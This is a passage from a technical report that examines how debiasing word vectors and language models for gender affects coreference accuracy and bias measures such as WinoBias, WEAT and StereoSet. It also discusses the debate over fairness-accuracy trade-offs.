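The table gives the gaps Dawkins found with the 2018 coreference system, with minus signs restored. The last column shows how often a classifier could recover a word's original gender leaning from its vector, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Vectors | WinoBias gap | WinoBias gap, swapped data | Second-order gap | Second-order gap, swapped data | Gender recovered |
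|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Hard Debias | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 | 94.6% |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| RAN-Debias | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 96.0% |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 | 74.8% |

Hard Debias with swapped data has the smallest WinoBias gap and the largest second-order gap, which SoWinoBias measures. Relative to the original system, it cut the WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 2.1 but raised the second-order gap from 17.4 to 27.0. Whether this combination appears to help or harm therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

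The gap widened because accuracy rose more on pro-stereotypical sentences (from 64.2% to 77.1%) than on anti-stereotypical ones (from 46.8% to 50.1%). Someone who wants the fewest errors might prefer this system to the original, but someone who wants equal treatment would not.

SoWinoBias has 4,096 sentences in each half, but they combine only 32 occupations and 32 adjectives, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 4,096 independent sentences. Each score also appears to come from a single training run. If the second-order gap varies between runs as much as the WinoBias gap seems to, the 9.6-point rise could be due to chance. Still, a gap of 27 points is strong evidence that removing the bias WinoBias measures can leave a large bias of another kind.

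With ordinary training data, the best of the four debiasing methods depends on the measure. GN-GloVe has the smallest WinoBias gap, RAN-Debias has the smallest second-order gap, and INLP hides gender best. Results also depend on the coreference system. The paper that introduced RAN-Debias reports a gap of only 0.4 points with the 2017 system, but the gap was 19.6 points with the 2018 system.

### Bias measured in the vectors themselves

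The last column of the table comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which argued that Hard Debias and GN-GloVe mostly hide bias instead of removing it. After Hard Debias, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leanings into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words after Hard Debias and 85.6% after GN-GloVe, compared with nearly 100% before debiasing.

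Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of them after Hard Debias and 96.5% after GN-GloVe. They worry that a program for screening job applications could use these remaining patterns to favour men even if the applications contain no gendered words.

Recoverable gender is a poor guide to what a coreference system will do, though it is a good reason not to call the vectors unbiased. A classifier could recover gender from the GN-GloVe vectors 99.4% of the time, yet the WinoBias gap was only 2.3. INLP removed the most gender information but had the largest second-order gap with ordinary training data. Dawkins concludes that hiding gender from a linear classifier isn't enough to remove second-order bias, and isn't necessary when swapped data is available.

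Another common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each occupation, it takes the average similarity to a list of male words minus the average similarity to a list of female words:

*s*(*w*) = mean similarity of *w* to male words − mean similarity of *w* to female words

The effect size is the average of *s* over stereotypically male occupations minus the average over stereotypically female ones, divided by the standard deviation of *s* across all the occupations. Other word lists, such as science and arts terms, can replace the occupations.

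Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in actual systems. They raised or lowered the bias in word vectors, retrained the 2017 coreference system on each set, and compared WEAT with the WinoBias gap. The two were moderately correlated for word2vec vectors but not for fastText. The researchers found no reliable relationship in hate speech detection either, and advised testing applications directly.

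Part of the problem was that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had used WEAT word lists about careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias is about specific occupations. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* with 45 sets of vectors and with word lists taken from WinoBias. The correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new ones. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same sensitivity to the choice of data in language models, where a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured bias inside the model on a different dataset.

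WEAT can't replace WinoBias, even if their scores are highly correlated. Katô and Miyao found that vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced a WinoBias gap of about 10 points, so relying on WEAT would understate the bias.

Hard Debias may change the vectors only superficially, but it still reduced bias in coreference, cutting the Type 1 gap on WinoBias by 10 points in one system and 22 in another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods of this kind, which subtract a gender direction, because they expected them to improve WEAT without changing bias in applications.

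### Why a single ratio is misleading

The number of points of bias removed per point of F1 lost is a simple but possibly misleading summary of a debiasing method. Double-Hard Debias cut the Type 1 gap by 21.8 points and lost 0.1 points of F1, a ratio of 218. Hard Debias cut the gap by 9.9 points and lost 0.3 points of F1, a ratio of 33. By this measure, Double-Hard Debias seems nearly seven times as efficient.

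Most of that difference comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Because of rounding, a loss reported as 0.1 points could be anything from just above zero to 0.2, so the ratio could be as low as 109 or have no upper limit. Chance adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for the loss runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.9, and a ratio can't summarise that range because it includes zero.

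Ratios also fail when a method improves both scores. Dawkins found that RAN-Debias with ordinary training data reduced the gap by 9.4 points and raised F1 by 0.1 points. The ratio is −94, which would put the method at the bottom of a ranking even though it had no measured loss of accuracy.

A better approach is to report the two changes separately, each with its own interval. Someone who needs a single number can decide beforehand how much F1 to give up for each point the gap shrinks. At 0.02 points of F1 per point of gap, Double-Hard Debias has a net benefit of 0.02 × 21.8 − 0.1 = 0.34 and Hard Debias has a net loss of 0.10. The margin of error on these net figures is still at least ±0.8, too wide to separate the methods, but it is finite, and a better result always gets a higher number. This method requires a value judgement, and stating it lets readers substitute their own.

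### Tracing a frontier

A trade-off is usually drawn as a curve. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) gives the example of a company that can turn a fixed amount of steel into cars or planes. The curve, or frontier, shows the best possible combinations of cars and planes. A company on the curve must give up cars to build more planes, but one below it is wasting steel and could build more of both.

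Each debiased system is a single point on such a graph, which isn't enough to show whether the system is on the frontier. If method A has a smaller gap and a lower F1 than method B, A may be a worse method, or it may be equally good but applied more strongly. To find out, a researcher has to run each method at several strengths and compare the gaps at equal F1.

The ranking of methods can also change along the curve, which a comparison at one strength would miss. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) varied the strength of several methods for training fair classifiers. Many produced fair results when accuracy was low but quickly became less fair as accuracy rose.

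Most debiasing methods have a setting that could be varied to trace the tradeoff between bias and accuracy. INLP can stop after any number of rounds, GN-GloVe has weights on its gender terms, and Hard Debias has a softer version. But the papers that introduced these methods generally test coreference at a single setting. Katô and Miyao varied the strength of two other methods and scored their coreference systems on both WinoBias and OntoNotes, but they reported correlations between bias measures instead of plotting bias against F1.

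The training times suggest that measuring the frontier between accuracy and bias is practical. Each coreference system took about 1.25 hours to train on one GPU. Ten runs at each of four debiasing strengths, plus ten with the original vectors, would take 50 × 1.25 = 62.5 hours, or less than three days. The researcher should choose the best strength on the development data, because choosing it on the test data would make the frontier look better than it is.

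### When lost F1 is a lost stereotype

So far, this report has counted a fall in OntoNotes F1 against debiasing. That assumes OntoNotes is a fair test, but there is reason to doubt this because it represents men and women differently. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of its entities with gendered pronouns are male, and that mentions of men are more than twice as likely to contain a job title as mentions of women. Both patterns hold across genres.

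A system that assumes an unknown person with a job title is male will be right more often than not on OntoNotes. If debiasing removes that assumption, F1 falls, even if the system is no worse at using the evidence in the text.

The 2017 system's 0.5-point drop on the gender-reversed development documents gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the whole drop came from a tendency to treat people as male. A system of equal ability without that tendency would score about halfway between the two results on both sets, losing about 0.25 points on the original documents and gaining about 0.25 on the reversed ones. That loss is close to the typical published loss of 0.3.

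The calculation shows that the bias in the test could account for nearly all of a typical loss, but it doesn't prove that the published losses are harmless. Faulty swaps may explain part of the 0.5-point difference, and a system can also learn gender stereotypes from its training documents, where debiasing the vectors wouldn't remove them. Testing on the reversed documents would help identify the cause of a loss, because scores there should rise if the system has lost a stereotype and fall if it has lost ability.

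### The case that trade-offs are inherent

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have argued about the same question more generally. On one side are mathematical results that limit how accurate any fair system can be. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) considers demographic parity, which requires a system to give the same share of each group a favourable decision. If the groups differ in how many people actually qualify, the error rates must satisfy:

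error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference between the shares who qualify

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. If a bank approves 50% of each group, the people it rejects who would have repaid make up at least 10% of the first group, and the people it approves who won't repay make up at least 10% of the second. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever algorithm the bank uses.

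Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper bound on accuracy under a different definition of fairness, equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same true positive and false positive rates. The bound depends on how much unfairness is allowed and how much the groups differ statistically. Poe and Elmestari (2023) go further, arguing that the trade-off is an external constraint and that treating it as a matter of perspective has misled the field.

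### The case that they come from skewed data

The opposing view is that the data used to measure accuracy is itself unfair. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this in *Unlocking Fairness*, using simulated data for which they had both true and biased labels. They trained classifiers on the biased labels. Fairer classifiers tended to be less accurate when measured against those labels, but were more accurate when measured against the true ones.

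Cooper and Abrams make a related argument about past discrimination in lending. If banks wrongly marked Black applicants as likely to default, a system that matches those records repeats the mistake, and the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is actually between fairness and unfairness. They add that "cost of accuracy" is as reasonable a phrase as "cost of fairness", and that using only the latter implies that fairness is what needs to be justified.

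One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man, since many researchers already knew that the trade-off involved accuracy on biased data. The reviewer later accepted that the confusion might be more common. Another reviewer objected that all the data was synthetic. *ABCFair* (2024) has since found the same reversal on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

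The result also depends on Wick and colleagues' assumption that the true labels are unrelated to group membership. When they dropped it, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy unless the bias in the labels was large enough, in which case it raised accuracy. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains the original results mathematically but also shows that minimising a measure of unfairness doesn't always recover the fair outcome. For example, a system can approve equal shares of two groups and still approve the wrong people.

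A third explanation is that data quality differs between groups. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that, for one definition of fairness, accuracy and fairness conflict when the available information separates qualified from unqualified people less well in one group than in the other. The conflict disappears when the information is equally good for both groups. On this view, better data can improve both accuracy and fairness.

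Evidence from practice is mixed, but it often suggests that models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) accepts that a trade-off is inevitable if the best model makes more errors on one group and nothing can improve its accuracy for that group, but notes that collecting more data can often improve it.

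### What the dispute means for coreference

The argument about false labels doesn't apply well to OntoNotes. The annotators marked whom each pronoun refers to, and there is no reason to think they systematically mislabeled references to women. When a debiased system links "she" to the wrong person, it has made a real mistake. The problem with OntoNotes is its selection of texts, so an F1 score can be correct for those documents and still be a poor estimate of performance on texts that mention more women.

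Wick and colleagues also simulated this kind of skew by training on biased samples and testing on balanced data. Fairness and accuracy again rose and fell together, but two standard methods for training fair classifiers overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Overcorrection may also explain the reversed WinoBias gaps with swapped data. OntoNotes can't be used to measure the benefit of correcting the skew because its test documents share it.

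A perfect coreference system would get every WinoBias sentence right, so it would have no bias gap and lose no accuracy. The limit for demographic parity therefore doesn't apply to WinoBias either. Accuracy and fairness conflict only because real systems are imperfect and gender helps them guess. On Type 1 sentences, where the 2017 system often can't work out the answer, giving up gender cues would lower accuracy on text whose gender balance in each occupation matches the workforce. On Type 2 sentences, where grammar gives the answer, Double-Hard Debias improved both accuracy and fairness. The trade-off should therefore shrink as systems get better at using the rest of the sentence.

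More training text about women could also help. Cooper and Abrams object to collecting more data about disadvantaged groups because it can increase surveillance of people who are already closely watched. That is a serious concern for court or medical records, but much less so for published news stories, which make up a large part of OntoNotes.

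## Whether the results carry over to contextual embeddings and language models

The typical loss of 0.3 points was measured with static vectors in coreference systems that newer ones now outperform. The 2017 system scores 67.2 on OntoNotes. *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations* (Grenander, Cohen and Steedman, 2025) lists nine later results. The highest is 83.3, from a system built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. Debiasing a model like that changes much more than a list of word vectors, and it can lower accuracy for different reasons.

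### What changes when vectors depend on context

Hard Debias computes a new vector for "nurse" once, and every sentence then uses it. A contextual model computes a different vector for "nurse" in each sentence, based partly on the words around it. In "the nurse said she was tired", the vector should reflect that this nurse is a woman, because a coreference system can use that information. Debiasing a contextual model therefore has to remove the assumption that nurses are women without removing the information that this particular nurse is a woman.

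In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) swapped the genders in 400 OntoNotes sentences with gendered words and measured how ELMo's vectors for occupation words changed. Gender in GloVe has one main direction, but these changes had two. One separated male contexts from female ones, and the other separated words such as "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". A method that removed both would also remove the information in the sentence about the person's gender.

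ELMo also represented women's gender less reliably. A classifier given only the vector for an occupation word identified the person's gender 95.1% of the time for men and 80.6% for women. The test was small, and the difference comes to about nine sentences out of 62. But the difference is consistent with ELMo's training text, which has 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones.

Language models have many layers, each of which computes new vectors from those in the layer before. If a method removes gender from one layer, later layers may be able to rebuild it from the surrounding words. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied the subtraction from Hard Debias to every word, including "she" and "mother", in either the second-to-last layer or all of the last five. They calculated the gender direction from the final layer, although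 gender may lie along a different direction in earlier ones.

The subtraction reduced stereotyping in fewer than half of tests (35% with one layer and 42.5% with five). Most other methods retrain the model or edit its weights. Changing a language model's weights can affect everything it does, whereas editing the static vector for "nurse" leaves the vector for "Tuesday" unchanged.

### OntoNotes F1 with ELMo

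Zhao and colleagues' 2019 paper comes closest to repeating the static check with contextual vectors. It compares the 2017 system, which uses GloVe, with the 2018 system, which adds ELMo, and tries two remedies for bias. One is gender-swapped training data. The other leaves the trained system unchanged, runs ELMo on each test sentence and on a gender-swapped copy, and averages the two vectors for each word.

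The table gives scores on the development data. The gaps were calculated for this report from the published pro- and anti-stereotypical scores. The two versions of averaging appear to differ in whether the GloVe vectors were also neutralised.

| Vectors | Remedy | OntoNotes F1 | Type 1 pro | Type 1 anti | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | None | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
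| GloVe | Swapped data | 65.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo | None | 72.7 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo | Swapped data | 71.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo | Averaging | 71.0 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| GloVe and ELMo | Averaging, second version | 71.1 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The system scored 5.0 points higher on OntoNotes with ELMo than with GloVe. Its Type 1 gap widened from 26.6 to 29.6 points, an increase of 11%, although Zhao and colleagues describe the disparity as nearly 30% higher. A difference of 3 points could easily be chance. The Type 2 gap nearly halved. Better vectors seem to have helped on Type 2 sentences, where grammar gives the answer, without making the system less reliant on stereotypes in Type 1 sentences, where it doesn't.

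Swapped data almost eliminated both gaps, while averaging left a Type 1 gap of 11 to 15 points. Each method lowered OntoNotes F1 by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is more than five times the typical loss with static vectors and about twice the difference chance would usually produce between two single runs.

However, the loss may come from something other than removing bias. In the group's 2018 paper, replacing names with placeholders accounted for 1.3 of the 1.4 points lost. The 2019 paper doesn't say whether the ELMo experiments used placeholders too. If they did, that would explain why such different remedies led to almost the same loss. Dawkins later measured an average loss of about 0.5 points from swapped data in the same 2018 system, but doesn't mention placeholders. Averaging may also have lowered the score because nobody retrained the coreference system to fit the new vectors.

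The GloVe row with swapped data is also puzzling because its two bias gaps match those of the full package in the 2018 paper, but its OntoNotes score is 65.8 instead of 66.3. The 2019 paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports no repeated runs, sets no margin, and gives no separate OntoNotes scores for masculine and feminine pronouns.

### Coreference after mitigation in BERT

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of reducing bias while training BERT. One added gender-swapped text. The other increased dropout, on the theory that randomly interrupting the network weakens the associations it forms between words. For coreference, they then froze BERT's weights and trained a small network on top. For sentence similarity and predicting professions from biographies, they trained BERT's weights further.

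| Measure | Original BERT | More dropout | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correlation on Winogender | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Coreference F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Predicting professions from biographies | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The coreference score measures how well the small network decides whether two phrases from OntoNotes refer to the same thing. The usual OntoNotes F1 is for the full task, in which a system must also find the phrases and build clusters. That is much harder, so a score of 0.93 here doesn't mean that BERT would score 93 on the full task.

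More dropout lowered the coreference score from 93 to 88 out of 100, which increased the shortfall from a perfect score by about 70%. Accuracy on biographies didn't change, so a researcher who tested only biographies would have missed the drop. Swapped text lowered the coreference score by 1 point, but because the scores are rounded to whole points, the true difference could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2.

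Webster and colleagues averaged over five restarts, and the standard deviation of the coreference score rounds to zero. But the restarts seem to have repeated only the training for each task, not BERT's original training. In the MultiBERTs study, bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among BERT models trained from scratch with different seeds. The fall in correlation from 0.37 to 0.25 with swapped text could therefore be due to chance. Webster and colleagues didn't set a margin or break the coreference score down by gender.

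### Forgetting as a cause of lost accuracy

Training a language model on new text can overwrite some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, tested whether this explains the accuracy lost in debiasing. They trained BERT further on three kinds of news text, usually with 10,000 samples of each:

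- text with its gendered words swapped
- text with gendered words left as they were
- text with no gendered words

The researchers measured stereotyping with StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated completions of a text. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, and accuracy with SST, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones.

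Swapped and unswapped text caused about the same amount of forgetting and led to similar accuracy on SST, so swapping the genders doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Text with no gendered words caused the most forgetting and the lowest accuracy, but also brought the stereotype score to 50, which counts as unbiased. Apparently a model can score as unbiased because it has forgotten much of what it learned, including stereotypes.

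Liu, Chen and colleagues also tried two standard ways to limit forgetting. Mixing in more ordinary text made forgetting worse. Penalising changes in the model's predictions made little difference with BERT, and with the newer Llama-3.2-1B it prevented the debiasing from working. Differences between the three kinds of text were much smaller with Llama. The study covers one practical task, uses up to 400 training passes through the data, and reports neither repeated runs nor a margin. The evidence that forgetting matters is good for BERT but weaker for newer models.

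If further training itself lowers accuracy, comparing a debiased model with the original overstates how much accuracy is lost by removing bias. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) criticise other studies for ignoring the effect of further training. A fair comparison needs a third model, trained for just as long on the same text without the swaps. The difference in accuracy between that model and the debiased one is the effect of swapping. Someone who has to retrain the model to debias it still loses the full amount of accuracy, but better training methods might reduce that loss without leaving more bias.

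The choice of training text makes a large difference. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) compared plain gender swapping with a version in which a larger model rewrites the swapped sentences to sound more natural. They also discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences that were most ambiguous for the smaller model. The language-modelling score in the table is StereoSet's measure of how often a model ranks a meaningful option above an unrelated one.

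| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, rewritten sentences | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, rewritten sentences | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Both versions swap genders, but plain swapping lowered BERT's score by 11.5 points, while the rewritten sentences lowered it by only 1.2. Most of the loss therefore came from the unnatural text rather than from weaker gender associations. Parihar and colleagues report no repeated runs, but a 10-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

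The same paper shows that a bias score can be misleading without a measure of accuracy. BERT debiased with INLP had a nearly perfect stereotype score of 49.2, but its language-modelling score was only 50.3. Choosing at random would give about 50 on both, so INLP seems to have damaged the model so badly that its choices were close to random.

### Editing and unlearning in larger models

Some newer methods try to change only the weights responsible for stereotypes. BiasEdit trains small helper networks that calculate edits to chosen weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced BiasUnlearn in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. This method trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and anti-stereotyped ones more likely, and penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. The paper compares the language-modelling scores of both methods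 on four models.

| Model | Original score | Change with BiasEdit | Change with BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 92.2 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 92.5 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.3 | −13.6 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.1 | −26.1 | −0.4 |

(The BiasEdit figures for Mistral and Llama may be the wrong way round. The paper also combines each model's bias and language scores into one number, and those numbers match a fall of 26.1 for Mistral and 13.6 for Llama.)

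Both methods brought stereotype scores to within about 5 points of 50, so methods that reduce bias by similar amounts can differ greatly in how much they harm performance. This comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival to BiasEdit, but Chand and colleagues also found that BiasEdit sometimes does serious damage, lowering the language-modelling score by more than 20 points in one test.

The near-zero losses reported for BiasUnlearn may be underestimates. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, so the test sentences were very similar to the training sentences. When they trained on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences without the unlearning step, the language-modelling score rose by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They regard this as a sign of overfitting, and such a rise could hide a real loss.

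Their tests on other benchmarks are more informative. For versions of Mistral and Llama trained to follow instructions, scores on six language tasks changed by between −0.03 and +0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. On MT-bench, where another model grades answers out of 10, Mistral fell from 6.60 to 6.49 and Llama from 7.83 to 7.68. Without repeated runs or a margin of error, we can't tell whether these small losses are real or due to chance. None of the tests measures accuracy on men and women separately.

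### Effects on other kinds of bias

Debiasing static vectors for gender mostly leaves other associations alone, but changes to a language model can spread. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession in turn. This gave 160 debiased models, each of which they tested for all four kinds of bias. They judged the results with a score that combines bias and language ability:

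combined score = language-modelling score × (distance of the stereotype score from 0 or 100, whichever is nearer) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases, or about 33 of 160. It got significantly worse for the other kinds of bias in 31.5%, or about 151 of 480. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce only about 12 such declines, so the harm is widespread.

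A combined score can hide a drop in language modelling, though. A model with a language-modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If debiasing lowered those scores to 80 and 50, the combined score would rise to 80, even though the model became 10 points worse at telling sense from nonsense. The loss of utility is easier to see in the language-modelling score alone, which fell on average in seven of the ten models, usually by more in the smaller ones.

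Breaking results down by type of bias is better than reporting a single total, but the subgroups are small. This test uses 242 gender examples and 78 religion examples from StereoSet, so a stereotype score near 50 has a standard error of about 3 points for gender and 6 for religion. Testing ten models makes a chance finding somewhat less likely, but Chand and colleagues seem to have run each combination only once, and they set no margin for acceptable harm.

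### WinoBias and current language models

Researchers still use WinoBias with language models, but often not as a coreference test. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), the model fills in a missing pronoun in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because ... did not like the design". Either person could have disliked the design, so there is no right answer from which to compute accuracy. The test instead compares the probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped pronouns.

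The paper includes a simple check for damage, the probability that the model gives to any other word. One method reduced the gender gap almost to zero on Llama-3.2 but made other words much more likely, which suggests the model had lost some of its ability to write sensible sentences. The paper's own method kept that probability at zero. This check would catch a badly broken model, but not one that had become slightly worse at identifying who "she" refers to.

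*The Confidence Trap* (2026) examines calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the models tested on WinoBias, Gemma-2-9B had the worst calibration and favoured male pronouns. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the lowest calibration error overall, but its error was much higher for female pronouns than for male ones.

Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that coreference may stop being a useful way to measure bias, because models keep getting better at it. A model that always finds the right person has no gap to measure, even if it still stereotypes people in the text it writes. That would be good for coreference, but a small gap would no longer be much evidence of how biased the model is in other uses.

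### General benchmarks in place of OntoNotes

The 2025 and 2026 mitigation studies with accuracy tests mostly use general benchmarks instead of OntoNotes. One reason is training time. Each of Grenander and colleagues' coreference systems took about 24 hours to train on four GPUs, so the 32 runs needed to detect a loss of 0.3 points would take more than a month on that equipment. Another reason is that general language models produce text, not clusters of mentions. A 2024 approach that used one for coreference scored only 62.9 on OntoNotes, though that score is a poor guide to current models.

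General benchmarks are easier to run and cover more abilities. GLUE, for example, tests sentiment, grammar, paraphrase and logical inference. But only one of its nine tasks, WNLI, depends on working out what a pronoun refers to, and researchers often leave it out. So a model could become much worse at tracking references to women in a text without any change in its GLUE score.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, report some of the most careful GLUE results, averaged over five seeds. They trained three models to associate each profession equally with male and female words, which nearly eliminated the bias they measured. The table shows average GLUE scores, excluding WNLI, and the increase in the models' errors when predicting missing words. WikiText is ordinary Wikipedia text, and GAP consists of Wikipedia passages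 with ambiguous gendered pronouns.

| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | Increase in error, WikiText | Increase in error, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| BERT-large | 0.84 | 0.84 | 11.8% | 14.5% |

Debiasing did not lower GLUE scores, but it made all three models worse at predicting words. The decline was larger on GAP for each model, which suggests that debiasing did more harm where gendered pronouns matter. Part of that decline may be intended, since a debiased model should give "he" and "she" more similar probabilities. Separate error rates for pronouns and other words would show how much.

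The GLUE averages also have only two decimal places, so a loss of nearly a full point, three times the typical loss on OntoNotes, could be lost in rounding. Shrestha and Srinivasan did not set a margin, and they used five seeds for the debiasing but apparently not for the original models.

GLUE scores can fail to reveal severe damage to a model, as results for an older method called AttenD show. When Shrestha and Srinivasan applied AttenD to DistilBERT, the word-prediction error rose from about 0.5 to 10.8, roughly what a model would get by guessing at random from its vocabulary. Yet the paper that introduced AttenD had reported that it preserved GLUE scores. The two results come from separate training runs, so the model that did well on GLUE may have been less damaged. But models are also trained on each GLUE task before being tested on it, which gives a damaged model a chance to recover.

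Shrestha and Srinivasan also tested two Llama models. By the paper's measure, these models already treated the genders almost equally, so the researchers trained them to match the real share of women in each profession. The models' scores hardly changed on benchmarks that don't involve further training, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But matching the real shares strengthens gender associations, so the results can't show how removing them would affect scores.

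The original coreference check is still possible for models such as BERT. Researchers could train the same coreference system using the debiased models, the original models and a control trained on unswapped text. Xu and Choi's simplest systems of this kind took about seven hours per run on one GPU, so ten runs for each of the three would take 210 hours, or about nine days. The same runs could also provide separate scores for masculine and feminine pronouns, which GLUE can't.
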